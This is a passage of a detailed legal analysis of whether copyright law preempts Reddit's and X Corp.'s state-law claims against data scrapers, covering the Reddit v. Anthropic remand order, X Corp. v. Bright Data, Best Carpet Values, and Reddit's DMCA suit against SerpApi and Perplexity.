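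Reddit's User Agreement treats every visit as acceptance, so by Reddit's account nobody can read a post on the site without becoming a party. Terms that bind every visitor are much closer to a right against the world than ProCD's licence was. Judge Alsup made a similar point about X Corp.'s terms in his conflict preemption ruling. Property, intangible quotes him as describing them as "a massive regime of adhesive terms", meaning standard terms that users must take or leave.

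The User Agreement could not restrict a researcher who has never visited Reddit and downloads an archive of its posts from someone else's server, just as ProCD's license could not bind a person who found its disc in the street. Copyright could still restrict what that researcher does with the posts. Rub adds that contract remedies are more modest than copyright's and that contract law has no equivalent of copyright's liability for people who help others infringe. These differences offer little protection to a company that sends its own bots to the site, as Reddit alleges Anthropic did.

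The Solicitor General also thought the Genius case was a poor one for settling the law because Genius relied on a "browsewrap", a contract that visitors supposedly accept just by using a website. In her view, this weak form of agreement set the case apart from disputes over other contracts. Rub objects that contract law already enforces a browsewrap when the visitor knew about the terms or had clear enough notice of them, and that it would be odd to treat terms that pass that test differently.

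Rub is right that weak consent is mainly a problem for contract law. But the number of people bound still matters to preemption, because it undermines the claim that a contract doesn't restrict people outside it. Rub himself describes standard-form terms as creating an almost property-like scheme in a later post, *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For*. More broadly, he argues that courts should stop comparing contracts with copyright and look at whether a contract undermines copyright policy.

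### What *Best Carpet Values* gives each side

The website owners in *Best Carpet Values* had no express contract to enforce. Between March 2018 and April 2020, Google's search app for Android phones added a frame to the bottom of other companies' web pages. A user who expanded it saw banners for related websites, which could cover up to 80% of the screen. Some promoted the page owner's direct competitors. The owners sued for trespass to chattels, unjust enrichment and unfair competition, arguing that Google should have paid for the space. The trial judge let most of the case proceed, but the Ninth Circuit ordered its dismissal.

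The trespass claim failed under California property law. The owners claimed the copy of the website on each user's screen as their property. An intangible thing is property only if it can be precisely defined and exclusively controlled, and if its supposed owner has a legitimate claim to exclude others. Wallace found that a website copy met none of these requirements. It looks different on different devices, and the user decides what to do with it.

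That ruling is of little use to Anthropic because the owners had expressly said that Google did not trespass on their servers, whereas Reddit's trespass claim is about its servers. The court also did not decide whether copyright law preempts a trespass claim. The decision would matter if Reddit tried to claim Anthropic's copies of posts as Reddit's movable property. In *Web Page Framing Isn’t Trespass to Chattels*, the law professor Goldman (2024) welcomed the result but called the opinion "baroque, technical, and inaccessible".

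Anthropic has more to gain from the court's ruling that copyright law preempted the unjust enrichment claim. The trial judge had reasoned that the owners were not accusing Google of infringement. Wallace replied that preemption depends on the right a plaintiff asserts, and that the right to control how a website appears is equivalent to copyright's rights over display, reproduction and adaptation. Google's financial benefit was not an extra element, because a copyright owner can already recover an infringer's profits.

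The website owners had relied on *Grosso*, but the court distinguished it because the writer there alleged an actual agreement to pay, even if it was unstated. The owners relied instead on an obligation that the law would impose without any agreement. This distinction is a problem for Reddit's unjust enrichment claim, which is its fallback if there was no contract. Reddit argues that the claim has an extra element because Anthropic profited by breaking the contract. But if there was no contract, there was no breach to supply that element, and the claim looks much like the one that failed in *Best Carpet Values*.

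The contract claim is safer because the decision did not involve an express promise and left *Ryan* and *MDY* intact. Reddit can also point out that the owners argued Google had exceeded its permission to display their pages but never said what the limits of that permission were. Reddit's User Agreement sets detailed limits on automated access. Reddit still has to be careful with this argument, because a licensee who exceeds its permission by copying may simply be infringing copyright. The more Reddit describes scraping as unauthorised copying, the more easily Anthropic can argue that the claim belongs under the Copyright Act.

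## How the 2026 remand order treated each of Reddit's claims

In a 12-page order, Judge Thompson found an extra element in each of Reddit's five claims. The stronger elements concern servers and false statements, which have little to do with copyright. The weaker ones are close to an allegation that Anthropic used text without permission.

### Reddit's posts as copyright subject matter

Anthropic largely won the first step of the section 301 test. Rijo reports that the judge reviewed Reddit's communities, posts, comments and voting and concluded that the content is at least the kind of work the Copyright Act covers. She cited *Best Carpet Values* for the point that commercial websites are copyrightable, and *Craigslist v. 3Taps* that a website compiling existing material can be creative enough for copyright.

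In her tentative ruling, which MLex quotes, she wrote that the content "may fall" within the subject matter of copyright, and in the final order she wrote that it "likely" does. She did not need to be firmer, because Anthropic had to win both steps and she rejected its argument at the second. But if the California judge agrees with her on the first step, Reddit cannot save its claims by calling the posts mere data, and will need an extra element in each claim to avoid preemption.

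### The argument over scraping and copying

At the hearing on 24 March, the two sides argued over whether Reddit's ban on scraping was enough to separate its claims from copyright. Bloomberg Law reported that Ragesh Tangri, a lawyer for Anthropic, told the judge that scraping data is equivalent to copying it. That seems accurate as a description of what a scraper does, because a bot that kept nothing from Reddit's pages would be useless for training a model, and Reddit would have much less to sue over.

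Judge Thompson answered by pointing to the User Agreement. Anthropic's concession that the agreement allows bots but not scraping seems to help Reddit, because it accepts that the terms regulate how visitors behave. Anthropic can also use the concession, because if bots are allowed, sending one is not in itself a breach. A search engine's crawler and a scraper collecting training data may request the same pages from the same servers. The scraper differs mainly in what its owner does with the text afterwards, which is much closer to what copyright law governs than the use of a bot is.

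Reddit has a good argument against any bot that ignored its robots.txt file. The User Agreement permits crawling only within the limits of that file, so such a bot breaches the agreement with its first request, regardless of what happens to the page later. This argument applies only to visits made while those terms were in force.

### Contract: how and why Anthropic visited

According to Loeb & Loeb, the judge's analysis of the contract claim relied on the User Agreement's restrictions on methods of access and its ban on conduct that impairs Reddit's infrastructure. Crowell & Moring reports that she also treated the restriction on scraping for commercial use as different in kind from anything in the Copyright Act. Bloomberg Law's *Reddit Gets Anthropic AI Scraping Suit Sent Back to State Court* (2026) quotes the order's summary of the claims, which describes these restrictions together as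 limits on the "method and purpose of access".

Reddit's case for enforcing its limits on method is stronger than its case for enforcing its limits on purpose, because limits on method work like a ban on bots. Section 106 gives authors no general right to control commercial use, so Reddit can argue that its limits on purpose add something to copyright law, and the Seventh Circuit enforced a non-commercial licence in *ProCD*. But Genius's terms also banned commercial copying, and the Second Circuit held that copyright law preempted the claim to enforce them. A California judge who examines each promise separately, as *Kabehie* requires, could let Reddit sue over how Anthropic collected posts but not over its commercial use of them.

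Of these terms, the ban on impairing infrastructure has the least to do with copyright. As Reddit quotes it, the ban covers any use of the site that "could" overburden or disrupt the service, so Reddit may not have to prove that anything slowed down. But Reddit's main complaint is that Anthropic scraped posts and exploited them commercially. In its motion, Reddit calls the bans on scraping and commercial exploitation incidental to an agreement that governs use of the whole platform. That argument is weak because Reddit is suing on those bans, and the surrounding terms do not change what they forbid. Reddit had better support in *Cvent v. Eventbrite* (2010), where a federal court in Virginia held that copyright law did not preempt a contract claim based on a website's ban on scraping.

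Loeb & Loeb quotes the order as saying that the User Agreement imposes duties "quantitatively different" from those under the Copyright Act. The test requires a qualitative difference, and a contract that imposed more duties of the same kind would fail it. "Quantitatively" is probably a slip, since the judge used the correct word elsewhere in the order.

The Loeb & Loeb and Crowell & Moring summaries of Judge Thompson's order do not mention Judge Alsup's Bright Data ruling, and the reasoning they describe does not depend on agreeing or disagreeing with it.

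### Unjust enrichment: how Anthropic got the benefit

Reddit's theory that Anthropic profited by breaking a contract does not support the claim if there was no contract. According to Crowell & Moring, Judge Thompson relied more broadly on allegations that Anthropic bypassed technical safeguards, broke contractual limits on access, misrepresented its compliance and exploited the platform without authorisation.

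Anthropic could have bypassed safeguards or made false statements without agreeing to the User Agreement, so those two allegations are useful to Reddit even if the contract claim fails. The allegation of unauthorised exploitation adds very little, because any copyright owner could make the same allegation against an infringer.

A good objection to the judge's approach is that the test concerns the elements a plaintiff must prove, and unjust enrichment does not ordinarily require proof that the defendant evaded a technical barrier. On this view, she treated the alleged facts as though they were legal requirements. Reddit can answer that it must prove it would be unjust for Anthropic to keep the benefit, and that these facts explain why. That answer is reasonable if Reddit commits to that theory. If Reddit can also win by showing only that Anthropic used valuable posts without paying, the claim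 again looks like a copyright claim.

A federal court in New York later took a stricter view in Reddit's case against SerpApi and Perplexity. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) reports that the court held Reddit's unjust enrichment and unfair competition claims preempted because circumventing technical barriers did not make them qualitatively different from copyright claims. The barriers in that case protected Google's search results, whereas Reddit accuses Anthropic of getting past barriers on Reddit's own site. That difference matters a great deal to a trespass claim, but it is less clear why it should matter to a claim for the value of the posts.

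Reddit also says it wants payment for building and maintaining its platform, not for the posts themselves. It compares itself to the plaintiff in *Schrichte v. Tilleman* (2025), who developed and improved the defendant's software without being paid. The comparison is loose because Reddit built its own platform for its own business, and the benefit it says Anthropic received came mostly from what users had written.

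### Trespass: the servers

Judge Thompson let the trespass claim survive preemption. Loeb & Loeb says she did so for the same reasons as unjust enrichment, where she had relied on the bypassing of safeguards, although her summary of the claims also refers to "server impairment". Server impairment is a more direct reason and a sufficient one, because copyright includes no right to keep a server running smoothly, and a bot that overloads a server does the same damage whether or not it copies any posts.

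The judge did not need to decide whether the trespass claim was preempted, because Anthropic's notice of removal had not claimed that it was. Her ruling on trespass is probably correct but carries little weight as precedent. The Daily Journal reported that Anthropic later argued in state court that all of Reddit's claims rest on copying, an argument that seems hard to reconcile with its earlier position.

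The claim safest from preemption may also be worth the least. If each of Reddit's 100 million daily users loaded a single page, the roughly 100,000 bot visits Reddit alleges in the months after July 2024 would equal about 0.1% of one day's traffic. There may have been far more scraping before then, but Reddit's motion gives no count of it.

Reddit alleges that the bots reduced its server capacity, that large-scale scraping can slow the site for human users, and that the damage would grow if Anthropic continued or others did the same. Some of the load may have fallen on the outside networks Reddit pays to deliver its pages, rather than on its own servers. Those payments are a real cost to Reddit, but an increase in them is not interference with its servers.

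### Interference: Reddit's promises to its users

The interference claim concerns a different contract, the one between Reddit and its users. Crowell & Moring reports that Judge Thompson recognised a risk that such claims are preempted, as courts have found when the plaintiff really wanted compensation for infringement. She thought Reddit's claim was different because it sought to protect users' privacy rights, which come from that contract and are unrelated to reproduction or distribution.

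Reddit says Anthropic interfered in four ways: it refused to sign a licence with privacy protections, bypassed the Compliance API, trained its models on posts with no means of honouring deletions, and kept scraping after Reddit told it that this broke the User Agreement. Refusing the licence is an odd example of interference, because companies are generally free to turn down a contract.

Anthropic's best argument for preemption is that a right to have copies deleted is a right over copies. An author who wants others to stop reproducing a withdrawn story would normally rely on copyright. But someone who deletes a post about an illness wants strangers to stop reading about the illness, and would want that even if someone else had written about it. Copyright does not protect that interest, so I think the judge's distinction holds up better here than for the contract's limits on commercial purpose.

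The interference claim is harder to support on the facts. Reddit has to show that Anthropic disrupted a contract, and it relies partly on its promise to impose safeguards when it licenses content to other companies. Anthropic has no licence, so Reddit does not break that promise when Anthropic keeps a deleted post. Reddit also says that it owes users meaningful control over their content and data. That obligation could cover scraping by outsiders, depending on what the Privacy Policy commits Reddit to do about outsiders who copy public posts.

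### Unfair competition: three separate theories

California's unfair competition law prohibits business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. Each is a separate basis for a claim, and Reddit accepts in its motion that a court must test each one for preemption separately.

Under this theory, a practice is unlawful if it violates some other law. Loeb & Loeb reports that Judge Thompson relied on the alleged trespass and interference, so the theory depends on those two claims. If Reddit loses the interference claim, it could still use the trespass claim to support the theory.

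The judge's reasoning on unfairness is the weakest in the order. She accepted that Anthropic's alleged misappropriation of Reddit's content was enough to show an unfair advantage. Copyright owners make the same complaint when a competitor copies their work and profits from it, and calling the copying misappropriation does not require Reddit to prove anything more. Reddit had a better argument available, because its complaint also described the trespass and interference as unfair.

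For the fraudulent practices theory, the judge relied on the allegation that Anthropic publicly claimed to honour robots.txt while ignoring Reddit's file. Reddit's motion instead emphasises an Anthropic spokesperson's assurance in July 2024 that the company had stopped crawling the site. Either statement takes the theory well outside copyright, because a person can infringe copyright without deceiving anybody. Reddit has explained less clearly how the statements caused its losses. It says it lost licensing opportunities and server capacity, but scraping would have caused both losses even if Anthropic had said nothing. Reddit's case would be stronger if it showed that it believed the assurance and therefore delayed blocking the bots or going to court.

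### The problem of licence fees

Anthropic's most serious objection concerns the money Reddit seeks. In its opposition to remand, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court (2)* (2025), Anthropic argued that "mere labels" could not change the substance of the suit. Reddit's contract claim lists three kinds of harm: lost licensing revenue, higher server costs and a reduced ability to protect users' privacy. Lost licensing revenue surely accounts for most of the money. But copyright owners also sell permission to copy, so if a court awarded Reddit a fee for Anthropic's use of the posts, the remedy would be much the same as the one an author gets for infringement.

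Reddit's formal answer is that courts applying section 301 compare rights, not damages. A squatter and a tenant who stays after a lease ends may owe the same rent for different legal reasons. Reddit can also say that Google and OpenAI paid for more than permission to copy, because their licences come with the Compliance API and its deletion notices. Both points are fair, but the second leaves open how much of the price was for the service and how much for the text.

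Even if the contract claim survives, Reddit will not automatically recover a licence fee. Contract damages normally put the plaintiff where it would have been if the defendant had kept its promise. Anthropic's alleged promise was not to scrape without permission, and it could have kept that promise by buying a licence or by doing without Reddit's posts. Reddit would have earned money only if Anthropic had bought a licence. A judge could therefore fully accept Judge Thompson's preemption analysis and still award much less on the contract claim than the value of the training data.

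### Findings without evidence

Parts of the order read as though Reddit had already proved its case. According to Rijo, Judge Thompson found that the User Agreement binds Anthropic and wrote that Reddit "has met its burden of proof" by showing that Anthropic knowingly disrupted Reddit's contracts with users, though Anthropic bore the burden on the remand motion.

The order is not consistent about this. Crowell & Moring quotes another passage in which the judge wrote that Anthropic "allegedly misappropriated" Reddit's content. She was probably describing the complaint to decide what kind of rights Reddit was asserting.

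She could decide that without finding that a contract existed. A claim for breach of a website's terms may be quite different from a copyright claim even if the defendant never agreed to the terms. The claim would then fail because there was no contract, not because copyright law preempted it.

Anthropic can therefore still dispute whether its bots' visits amounted to agreement, whether the bots got past any technical barrier, and what the company knew about Reddit's promises to its users. It will probably have to wait until after any demurrer, because a California judge deciding one also assumes the alleged facts are true.

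## How X Corp. v. Bright Data found a conflict with copyright

Judge Alsup's conflict theory, which Anthropic can still raise in the California court, can defeat even a claim that has an extra element. X Corp. claimed that Bright Data had improperly accessed its computer systems and had copied and sold data from them. In his order of 9 May 2024 for the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Alsup dismissed the access claims because X Corp. had not alleged enough facts. He applied the conflict theory only to the claims about copying and selling, and held that copyright law preempted them.

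Of X Corp.'s six claims, those for trespass and fraud concerned access, and those for misappropriation and unjust enrichment concerned data. The contract and interference claims concerned both, so Alsup split each into an access part and a data part.

Bright Data sold data sets it had scraped, software that let customers scrape for themselves, and a service that routed customers' requests through intermediary computers. X Corp. accused it only of taking material that anyone could see without logging in. X Corp. charged developers a subscription to retrieve the same kind of data.

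### The complaints about access

The California Supreme Court held in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003) that unauthorized use of a computer is trespass to chattels only if it physically damages the machine, impairs its condition, quality or value, or deprives the owner of it for a substantial time. According to Alsup's May 2024 order, X Corp. mostly repeated the wording of this test without describing any harm. He refused to assume that a scraper burdens a server more than a person does, because a scraper may need only one file from a page, while a person's browser needs dozens. When he asked at a hearing whether Bright Data was intruding, X Corp.'s lawyer could not tell him.

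The fraud claim had a similar gap. Anyone could read the posts without an account, so Bright Data had no need to pose as somebody else. Alsup saw nothing inherently deceptive in changing a request's IP address.

Alsup was more receptive to X Corp. on whether a contract existed. Bright Data had opened an X account by 2016 and said it had ended the agreement by closing the account. Alsup held that the terms still bound Bright Data because it knew what they said when it scraped. He thought Ninth Circuit precedent should protect many ordinary visitors from X Corp.'s terms, but not a sophisticated company with actual knowledge of them. The access part of the contract claim failed only because X Corp. had not alleged any loss from the access. Reddit can use Alsup's reasoning about knowledge, since it says it told Anthropic that scraping broke the User Agreement.

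### From equivalence to conflict

Bright Data at first mentioned copyright preemption only in passing. At a hearing in January 2024, Alsup told X Corp., "you don't own the internet", according to Law360's *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd*. He also asked for more briefing, and Bright Data then expanded its preemption argument.

Alsup asked whether X Corp.'s state-law claims conflicted with the Copyright Act, without deciding whether its rights were equivalent to copyright, which is the question under section 301. He relied on a sentence in *Ryan* that a state claim survives if it falls outside section 301 and does not otherwise conflict with the Act. On his reading, X Corp. had to meet both conditions. The Supreme Court has called it a matter of judgment whether a state law is enough of an obstacle to Congress's purposes to be preempted. Rub welcomed the shift from equivalence to conflict, and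 also thought it a smart way to avoid the Ninth Circuit decisions that reject express preemption of contract claims.

Alsup took his method from *In re Jackson* (2020), a Second Circuit decision about the right of publicity, which protects people against unauthorised commercial use of their identity. As Rub describes it, a judge considers how closely the interests behind the state claim resemble those that copyright already serves, and how seriously the claim would interfere with the copyright system. Preemption becomes more likely as the overlap in interests grows or the interference gets worse.

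### How the terms interfered with copyright

Suppose a photographer posts a picture on X and is happy for anyone to copy it. X Corp. has only a non-exclusive licence to the picture, so copyright law gives it no power to stop the copying. But its terms forbid copying or distributing the picture except through X Corp.'s own tools. If a court enforced those terms, X Corp. could overrule the photographer and charge for something the photographer gives away. Judge Alsup contrasted this with a platform removing an infringing post at the copyright owner's request, where it acts for the owner.

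Rub accepts that this conflict might seem minor, because X's users are not in the business of licensing scrapers. The conflict is also narrower than Alsup made it sound. Alsup pointed out that users let X Corp. make their posts available to the world and allow others to do the same, but users give that permission to X Corp., which can choose whether to pass it on. A photographer who posts a picture on X and says nothing more has not given everyone permission to copy it. A scraper that copies the picture may therefore be infringing, and if it is, X Corp.'s ban takes away no freedom that copyright law allowed.

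Fair use matters most when the owner has not given permission, but X Corp.'s terms ban scraping for any purpose without its written consent. Alsup did not decide whether Bright Data's copying was fair use. He objected that the terms would make fair use irrelevant, because even someone with a perfect fair use argument would have to get X Corp.'s permission and pay for it.

Rub calls the fair use conflict the crux of the decision and says Alsup's approach could challenge almost every ban on scraping. He also anticipates the main criticism, that Alsup came close to treating fair use as a right when it is only a defence to an infringement claim. The criticism is a good one, because the statute provides that fair use does not infringe copyright but does not stop people from promising to forgo it. A museum can admit visitors on condition that they take no photographs, even if some would be fair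 use.

Alsup's last objection concerned likes, user names and short comments, which often have too little originality for copyright protection. He held that X Corp. could not use its terms to stop others from copying material that Congress had left free for anyone to copy. JD Supra questioned how such material could support preemption when it falls outside copyright law. X Corp. argued similarly when it tried to revive the case later that year, citing a clause in section 301 that preserves state-law rights over works outside the subject matter of copyright. Alsup (2024), in *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd*, replied that material can belong to a category copyright covers even if copyright does not protect it.

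That reply follows Ninth Circuit precedent on section 301. Alsup took the underlying principle from a Supreme Court case, *Goldstein v. California* (1973), which supports his ruling less. The Court upheld a California law against pirating sound recordings that federal copyright did not protect, so states can restrict some copying that Congress has not addressed. Alsup therefore had to show that Congress wanted the material to stay free to copy, which is easier to show for bare facts, such as who follows whom, than for everything on his list.

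### Why standard-form terms mattered

A rule against every contract that limits fair use would also undo many confidentiality agreements and ordinary licences. Alsup avoided that result by distinguishing X Corp.'s terms from a contract negotiated between two sophisticated parties. X Corp. claimed to bind hundreds of millions of users to the same terms, and he thought that terms applied on that scale would change the rights of the public.

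Rub gives another reason to treat negotiated contracts differently. When two companies negotiate a deal over data, a state that enforces it respects their choices and helps resources go where people value them. Those interests count against preemption even if the platform only wants money, but they are much weaker when the visitor had no chance to negotiate.

The distinction is hard to apply consistently. ProCD's licence was also a standard form, and the Seventh Circuit enforced it. Bright Data was a sophisticated company that knew the terms, as Alsup had found, and it could have bought a subscription. Alsup judged the terms by their effect on everybody, whereas a court hearing a contract claim would ordinarily look at the two parties. His approach makes sense if the harm comes from closing off a public source of information. Easterbrook left some room for it in *ProCD*, where he noted with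 approval another court's view that some applications of contract law could interfere with national objectives.

The reasoning also extends beyond scraping. The law firm Davis Polk warned that it appears to threaten any contract term that limits the use of third-party data a company neither owns nor exclusively licenses. For example, a company that sells access to a database of other people's reviews might have trouble enforcing its standard limits on how customers use them.

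Alsup wrote that copyright law should not preempt a platform's claims to protect its users' privacy, because protecting privacy is not copyright's function. X Corp. could not use this exception because it had complained that scraping hurt its own sales of data, and Alsup wrote that it was "happy to allow" copying as long as it got paid.

### The case for leaving contracts to the states

Section 301 preempts state rights equivalent to copyright, but it also preserves state remedies for violations of rights that are not equivalent, in a provision that Reddit cited in its motion. A defender of platform terms can argue that Congress thereby chose to let states enforce claims that have an extra element, and that a judge who then finds a conflict with copyright's broader purposes is reopening a question Congress settled.

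Alsup's position has support in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), an airbag case in which the Supreme Court held that a clause preserving state claims does not prevent ordinary conflict preemption. But such a clause is still evidence of what Congress wanted, so a court should need a stronger reason to treat a claim as an obstacle to federal law when Congress expressly preserved that kind of claim. Alsup's order does not discuss this difficulty.

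The other main difficulty is the Ninth Circuit's tolerance of contracts. *Ryan* and *MDY* concerned express preemption, so they did not control the conflict question, which Alsup noted the Ninth Circuit had not yet decided. But the Ninth Circuit's reasoning in those cases, that a contract binds only its parties, is also relevant to conflict preemption. If that reasoning is right, most contracts do little damage to the copyright system. Alsup could answer only that very few people fell outside X Corp.'s terms.

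He also relied heavily on the Ninth Circuit's warning in *hiQ v. LinkedIn* that platforms could create information monopolies. Rub, crediting McCarthy, notes that LinkedIn eventually won that case by enforcing its user agreement.

A platform's interest in its servers is much harder to dispute. Alsup called it "clear cut" and kept it out of his preemption analysis, which gave X Corp. an obvious way to improve its case.

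### X Corp.'s second attempt

Alsup gave X Corp. until 6 June 2024 to seek permission to file an amended complaint. Law360 reports that in July he disqualified X Corp.'s law firm, Quinn Emanuel, because it had represented Bright Data in a closely related matter. Quinn Emanuel now represents Reddit against Anthropic. X Corp. tried again with new lawyers, and on 26 November Alsup let the access claims proceed but refused to revive the claims about copying and selling.

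X Corp. now supported its trespass claim with figures, alleging that a scraper was at least a million times more burdensome than an ordinary user. By its account, scrapers made up only 3 to 5% of X's total traffic, but 10 to 20% at some moments and 99% of requests to some parts of the site. Because X assigns particular servers to particular kinds of request, some servers could fail while others sat idle. Scrapers also requested content that people rarely view, which X had to fetch from more expensive storage. X Corp. said it was spending over $100 million a year on extra capacity and still had intermittent failures.

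Bright Data argued that buying servers is not an injury to property if those servers then work properly. Judge Alsup replied that the spending was a measure of the harm scrapers had done to the original servers. He treated this as a plausible allegation and did not decide whether it was true.

X Corp. strengthened its fraud claim as well, alleging that most of its content had required a login since July 2023, that nobody could scrape on Bright Data's scale without deception, and that Bright Data used fake accounts and millions of rotating internet addresses to get around limits it knew about. Alsup also let X Corp. add claims under federal and state computer-access statutes and under a federal ban on circumventing technical barriers, because Bright Data had not opposed them at that stage.

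In arguing its claims about copying and selling, X Corp. disclaimed any exclusive copyright in its users' posts. For Alsup, this confirmed the problem, because X Corp. was conceding that the right to exclude belonged to someone else. He compared X Corp. to a historian who assembles quotations and facts into a manuscript. The historian may be able to sue a rival for unlawfully accessing the manuscript, but not for copying only the quotations and facts, however much work it took to collect them.

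X Corp. also argued that it could not comply with California privacy law because it could not ensure that scrapers deleted its users' data. Alsup responded that none of X Corp.'s claims sought to protect privacy. He also rejected the part of its unfair competition claim that alleged unfairness, partly because a company suing a direct competitor on that ground must show a threat to competition itself.

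The November order's treatment of damages is the hardest part to reconcile with the May ruling. X Corp. argued that, without Bright Data's tools, Bright Data's customers would have had to pay for an X subscription, and it claimed the lost fees as damages for improper access. Bright Data objected that customers paid those fees for scraping, not access. Alsup allowed the theory because customers could not have scraped without access, but he warned that it might fail as the facts developed. If it had succeeded, X Corp. could have recovered for access much the same money that copyright law barred it from recovering for copying. A platform could then avoid much of the May ruling by attributing its loss to improper access instead of copying.

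### Settlement and later rulings

No appeals court appears to have reviewed either order. Bloomberg Law's *X Must Face AI Antitrust Lawsuit From Israeli Data Scraper* (2025) reported that in April 2025 Alsup let most of Bright Data's antitrust counterclaims go ahead. Bright Data alleged that X Corp. was using its terms to monopolise public internet data and help xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Two months after that ruling, the companies told the court they had reached a settlement in principle, according to MLex's *X Corp. nears settlement with Bright Data in US case over data-scraping* (2025). Alsup paused the case so they could finish the deal, and Law360's coverage ends with that pause.

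No court appears to have squarely adopted or rejected the May 2024 ruling's conflict theory in 2025 or 2026, although *Elon Musk's Gifts to Web Scrapers*, another guest post on Goldman's blog, had called the ruling one of two landmark opinions for scrapers within 45 days. Judge Thompson could not have used the theory to keep Reddit's case against Anthropic in federal court. The New York court in Reddit's suit against SerpApi and Perplexity was well placed to adopt it, because that court sits in the circuit that decided *In re Jackson*, but it relied on the extra element test, according to Loeb & Loeb.

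### Reddit's User Agreement under Alsup's reasoning

Anthropic now argues both kinds of preemption in California. In its June 2026 demurrer, it described Reddit's asserted rights as "equivalent to, but in conflict with" those that copyright protects, according to MLex's *Reddit's data-scraping lawsuit against Anthropic preempted by copyright law, Anthropic argues* (2026). Reddit's terms are similar enough to X Corp.'s that all three of Alsup's objections apply, though not with equal force.

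Reddit has only a non-exclusive licence to its users' posts, yet its ban on scraping covers posts whose authors would let Anthropic train on them. Reddit answers that it does not stop users from asserting their own copyrights. X Corp. said much the same in its amended complaint, but Alsup rejected the argument because a copyright owner's rights include the choice not to exclude anyone. Reddit would do better to argue that permission to copy a post does not include permission to fetch it from Reddit's servers, since the author can still send Anthropic a copy directly.

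The fair use conflict is more serious for Reddit, because the User Agreement requires Reddit's consent even if training Claude on the posts is fair use. Reddit permits bots that obey robots.txt, which allows some fair uses, such as indexing by a search engine it has approved, but not scraping to train a commercial model without a licence.

Reddit's votes resemble the likes on X, which Alsup thought anyone should be free to copy. Anthropic's researchers relied on those votes in their 2021 paper, so some of the information that made Reddit useful to them is probably not protected by copyright. Reddit can argue that it spent years building the system that produced the votes, but the historian in Alsup's example could not recover for that kind of effort either.

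Reddit's User Agreement also binds visitors on a mass scale, and Anthropic never negotiated it. Reddit's licences with Google and OpenAI would be much safer from preemption under Alsup's reasoning, because those companies negotiated them.

Reddit's case differs most from X Corp.'s on privacy. Reddit bases its interference claim on its promises to users, whereas X Corp. raised deletion mainly to defend claims about something else. According to Loeb & Loeb, the New York court has also accepted that evading Reddit's deletion feature could harm Reddit's reputation, since the feature helps people speak candidly about subjects such as addiction and fertility. Alsup's privacy exception could therefore save the interference claim. It would help the contract claim less, because there Reddit seeks lost licensing revenue and so, like X Corp., objects to unpaid copying.

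Reddit's claim for harm to its servers does not conflict with copyright's purposes, but Reddit may need more facts to support it. Its allegation that bots reduced its server capacity more closely resembles the sentence that Alsup dismissed as conclusory in May 2024 than the traffic figures he accepted that November. Alsup was applying *Intel v. Hamidi*, which also binds the California judge in Reddit's case.

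## How other scraping cases came out, and why

On 31 July 2026, four months after Judge Thompson sent the Anthropic case back to state court, Judge Paul Engelmayer, a federal judge in New York, held that copyright law preempts Reddit's claims for unjust enrichment and unfair competition against SerpApi and Perplexity. Judge Thompson had found that the same kinds of claim were not preempted. SerpApi scrapes Google's search results and sells them, and Perplexity is an AI search company that allegedly used SerpApi's service to get Reddit posts. Judge Engelmayer let Reddit pursue most of its claims under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 federal law that forbids bypassing certain technical barriers around copyrighted works.

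### Reddit's suit over Google's search results

In its original complaint, Reddit (2025) alleged that Perplexity's citations to Reddit rose forty-fold after Reddit told it to stop. The complaint also accused SerpApi and two other scraping firms of fetching almost three billion pages of Google results containing Reddit material in two weeks of July 2025, according to Techdirt's *Reddit's 'AI Scraping' Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (2025).

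All those pages came from Google. SerpApi stresses in *Reddit's lawsuit is a dangerous attempt to expand platform power* that Reddit never accuses it of visiting Reddit's own site. Reddit therefore could not claim breach of contract or trespass, the claims that most distinguish its Anthropic case from a copyright case. Searching Google does not bind anyone to Reddit's User Agreement, and bots that search Google burden Google's servers rather than Reddit's. Reddit's state-law claims were for unjust enrichment, unfair competition and civil conspiracy.

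Reddit tried to use Judge Thompson's reasoning in its New York case. Its *Plaintiff's Consolidated Response in Opposition* (2026), filed 18 days after the court entered her order, cites the order to show that bypassing technical safeguards is an extra element. Reddit argued that its claims protect control over access, which a scraper violates before it copies anything. Engelmayer thought that the two claims he dismissed were essentially about unauthorised copying, regardless of how the defendants had reached the posts.

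A footnote in Reddit's brief helps explain why he was right about unjust enrichment. Perplexity had argued that the claim required wrongful conduct, and Reddit replied that New York law has no such requirement. If Reddit is right about that, it could win without proving that anybody bypassed anything. The same objection applies to Judge Thompson's treatment of unjust enrichment.

Engelmayer did accept circumvention as an extra element of the conspiracy claim. According to Loeb & Loeb, he reasoned that the underlying wrong was the DMCA violation the defendants had allegedly agreed to commit. The two results are consistent, because Reddit can prove this conspiracy only by proving an agreement to circumvent.

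The change of circuit explains only part of the difference from the Anthropic ruling. The Second Circuit, whose decisions bind Engelmayer, has been readier than the Ninth to find contract claims preempted, as *ML Genius* shows, but Reddit had no contract claim in New York. The two circuits are much closer on unjust enrichment, since the Ninth Circuit found such a claim preempted in *Best Carpet Values*. Engelmayer was also deciding the preemption defence itself on a motion to dismiss, without the presumption against federal jurisdiction that helped Reddit in California. His ruling is therefore the better guide to whether bypassing a barrier saves an unjust enrichment claim, though it is no guide to the contract and trespass claims against Anthropic.

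Reddit also had to describe its posts differently in the New York case, because a DMCA claim requires a copyrighted work. It told Engelmayer that its content was creative and protected, and conceded that the content fell within the subject matter of copyright. Against Anthropic, Reddit says the dispute has nothing to do with copyright. Both positions can be true, because preemption also depends on the right Reddit asserts, but the concession makes it even harder for Reddit to call its posts mere data in California.

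### The anti-circumvention route

Section 1201 of the DMCA prohibits three things relevant to scraping: bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, providing tools for doing so, and providing tools for defeating measures that prevent copying after access. Engelmayer let Reddit proceed on the first two claims and dismissed the third, because the barrier in the case keeps bots out but doesn't control what a visitor does with a page once it has loaded.

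That barrier is SearchGuard, which Google launched in January 2025. PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* describes how it works. When a query comes from an unfamiliar source, Google sends a challenge, a small program that requests information about the browser and its user. An ordinary browser responds without the user noticing. Software sending queries in bulk usually cannot respond, so Google blocks it. SerpApi allegedly made its queries look human and shared one browser's solved challenge with others that had not solved it.

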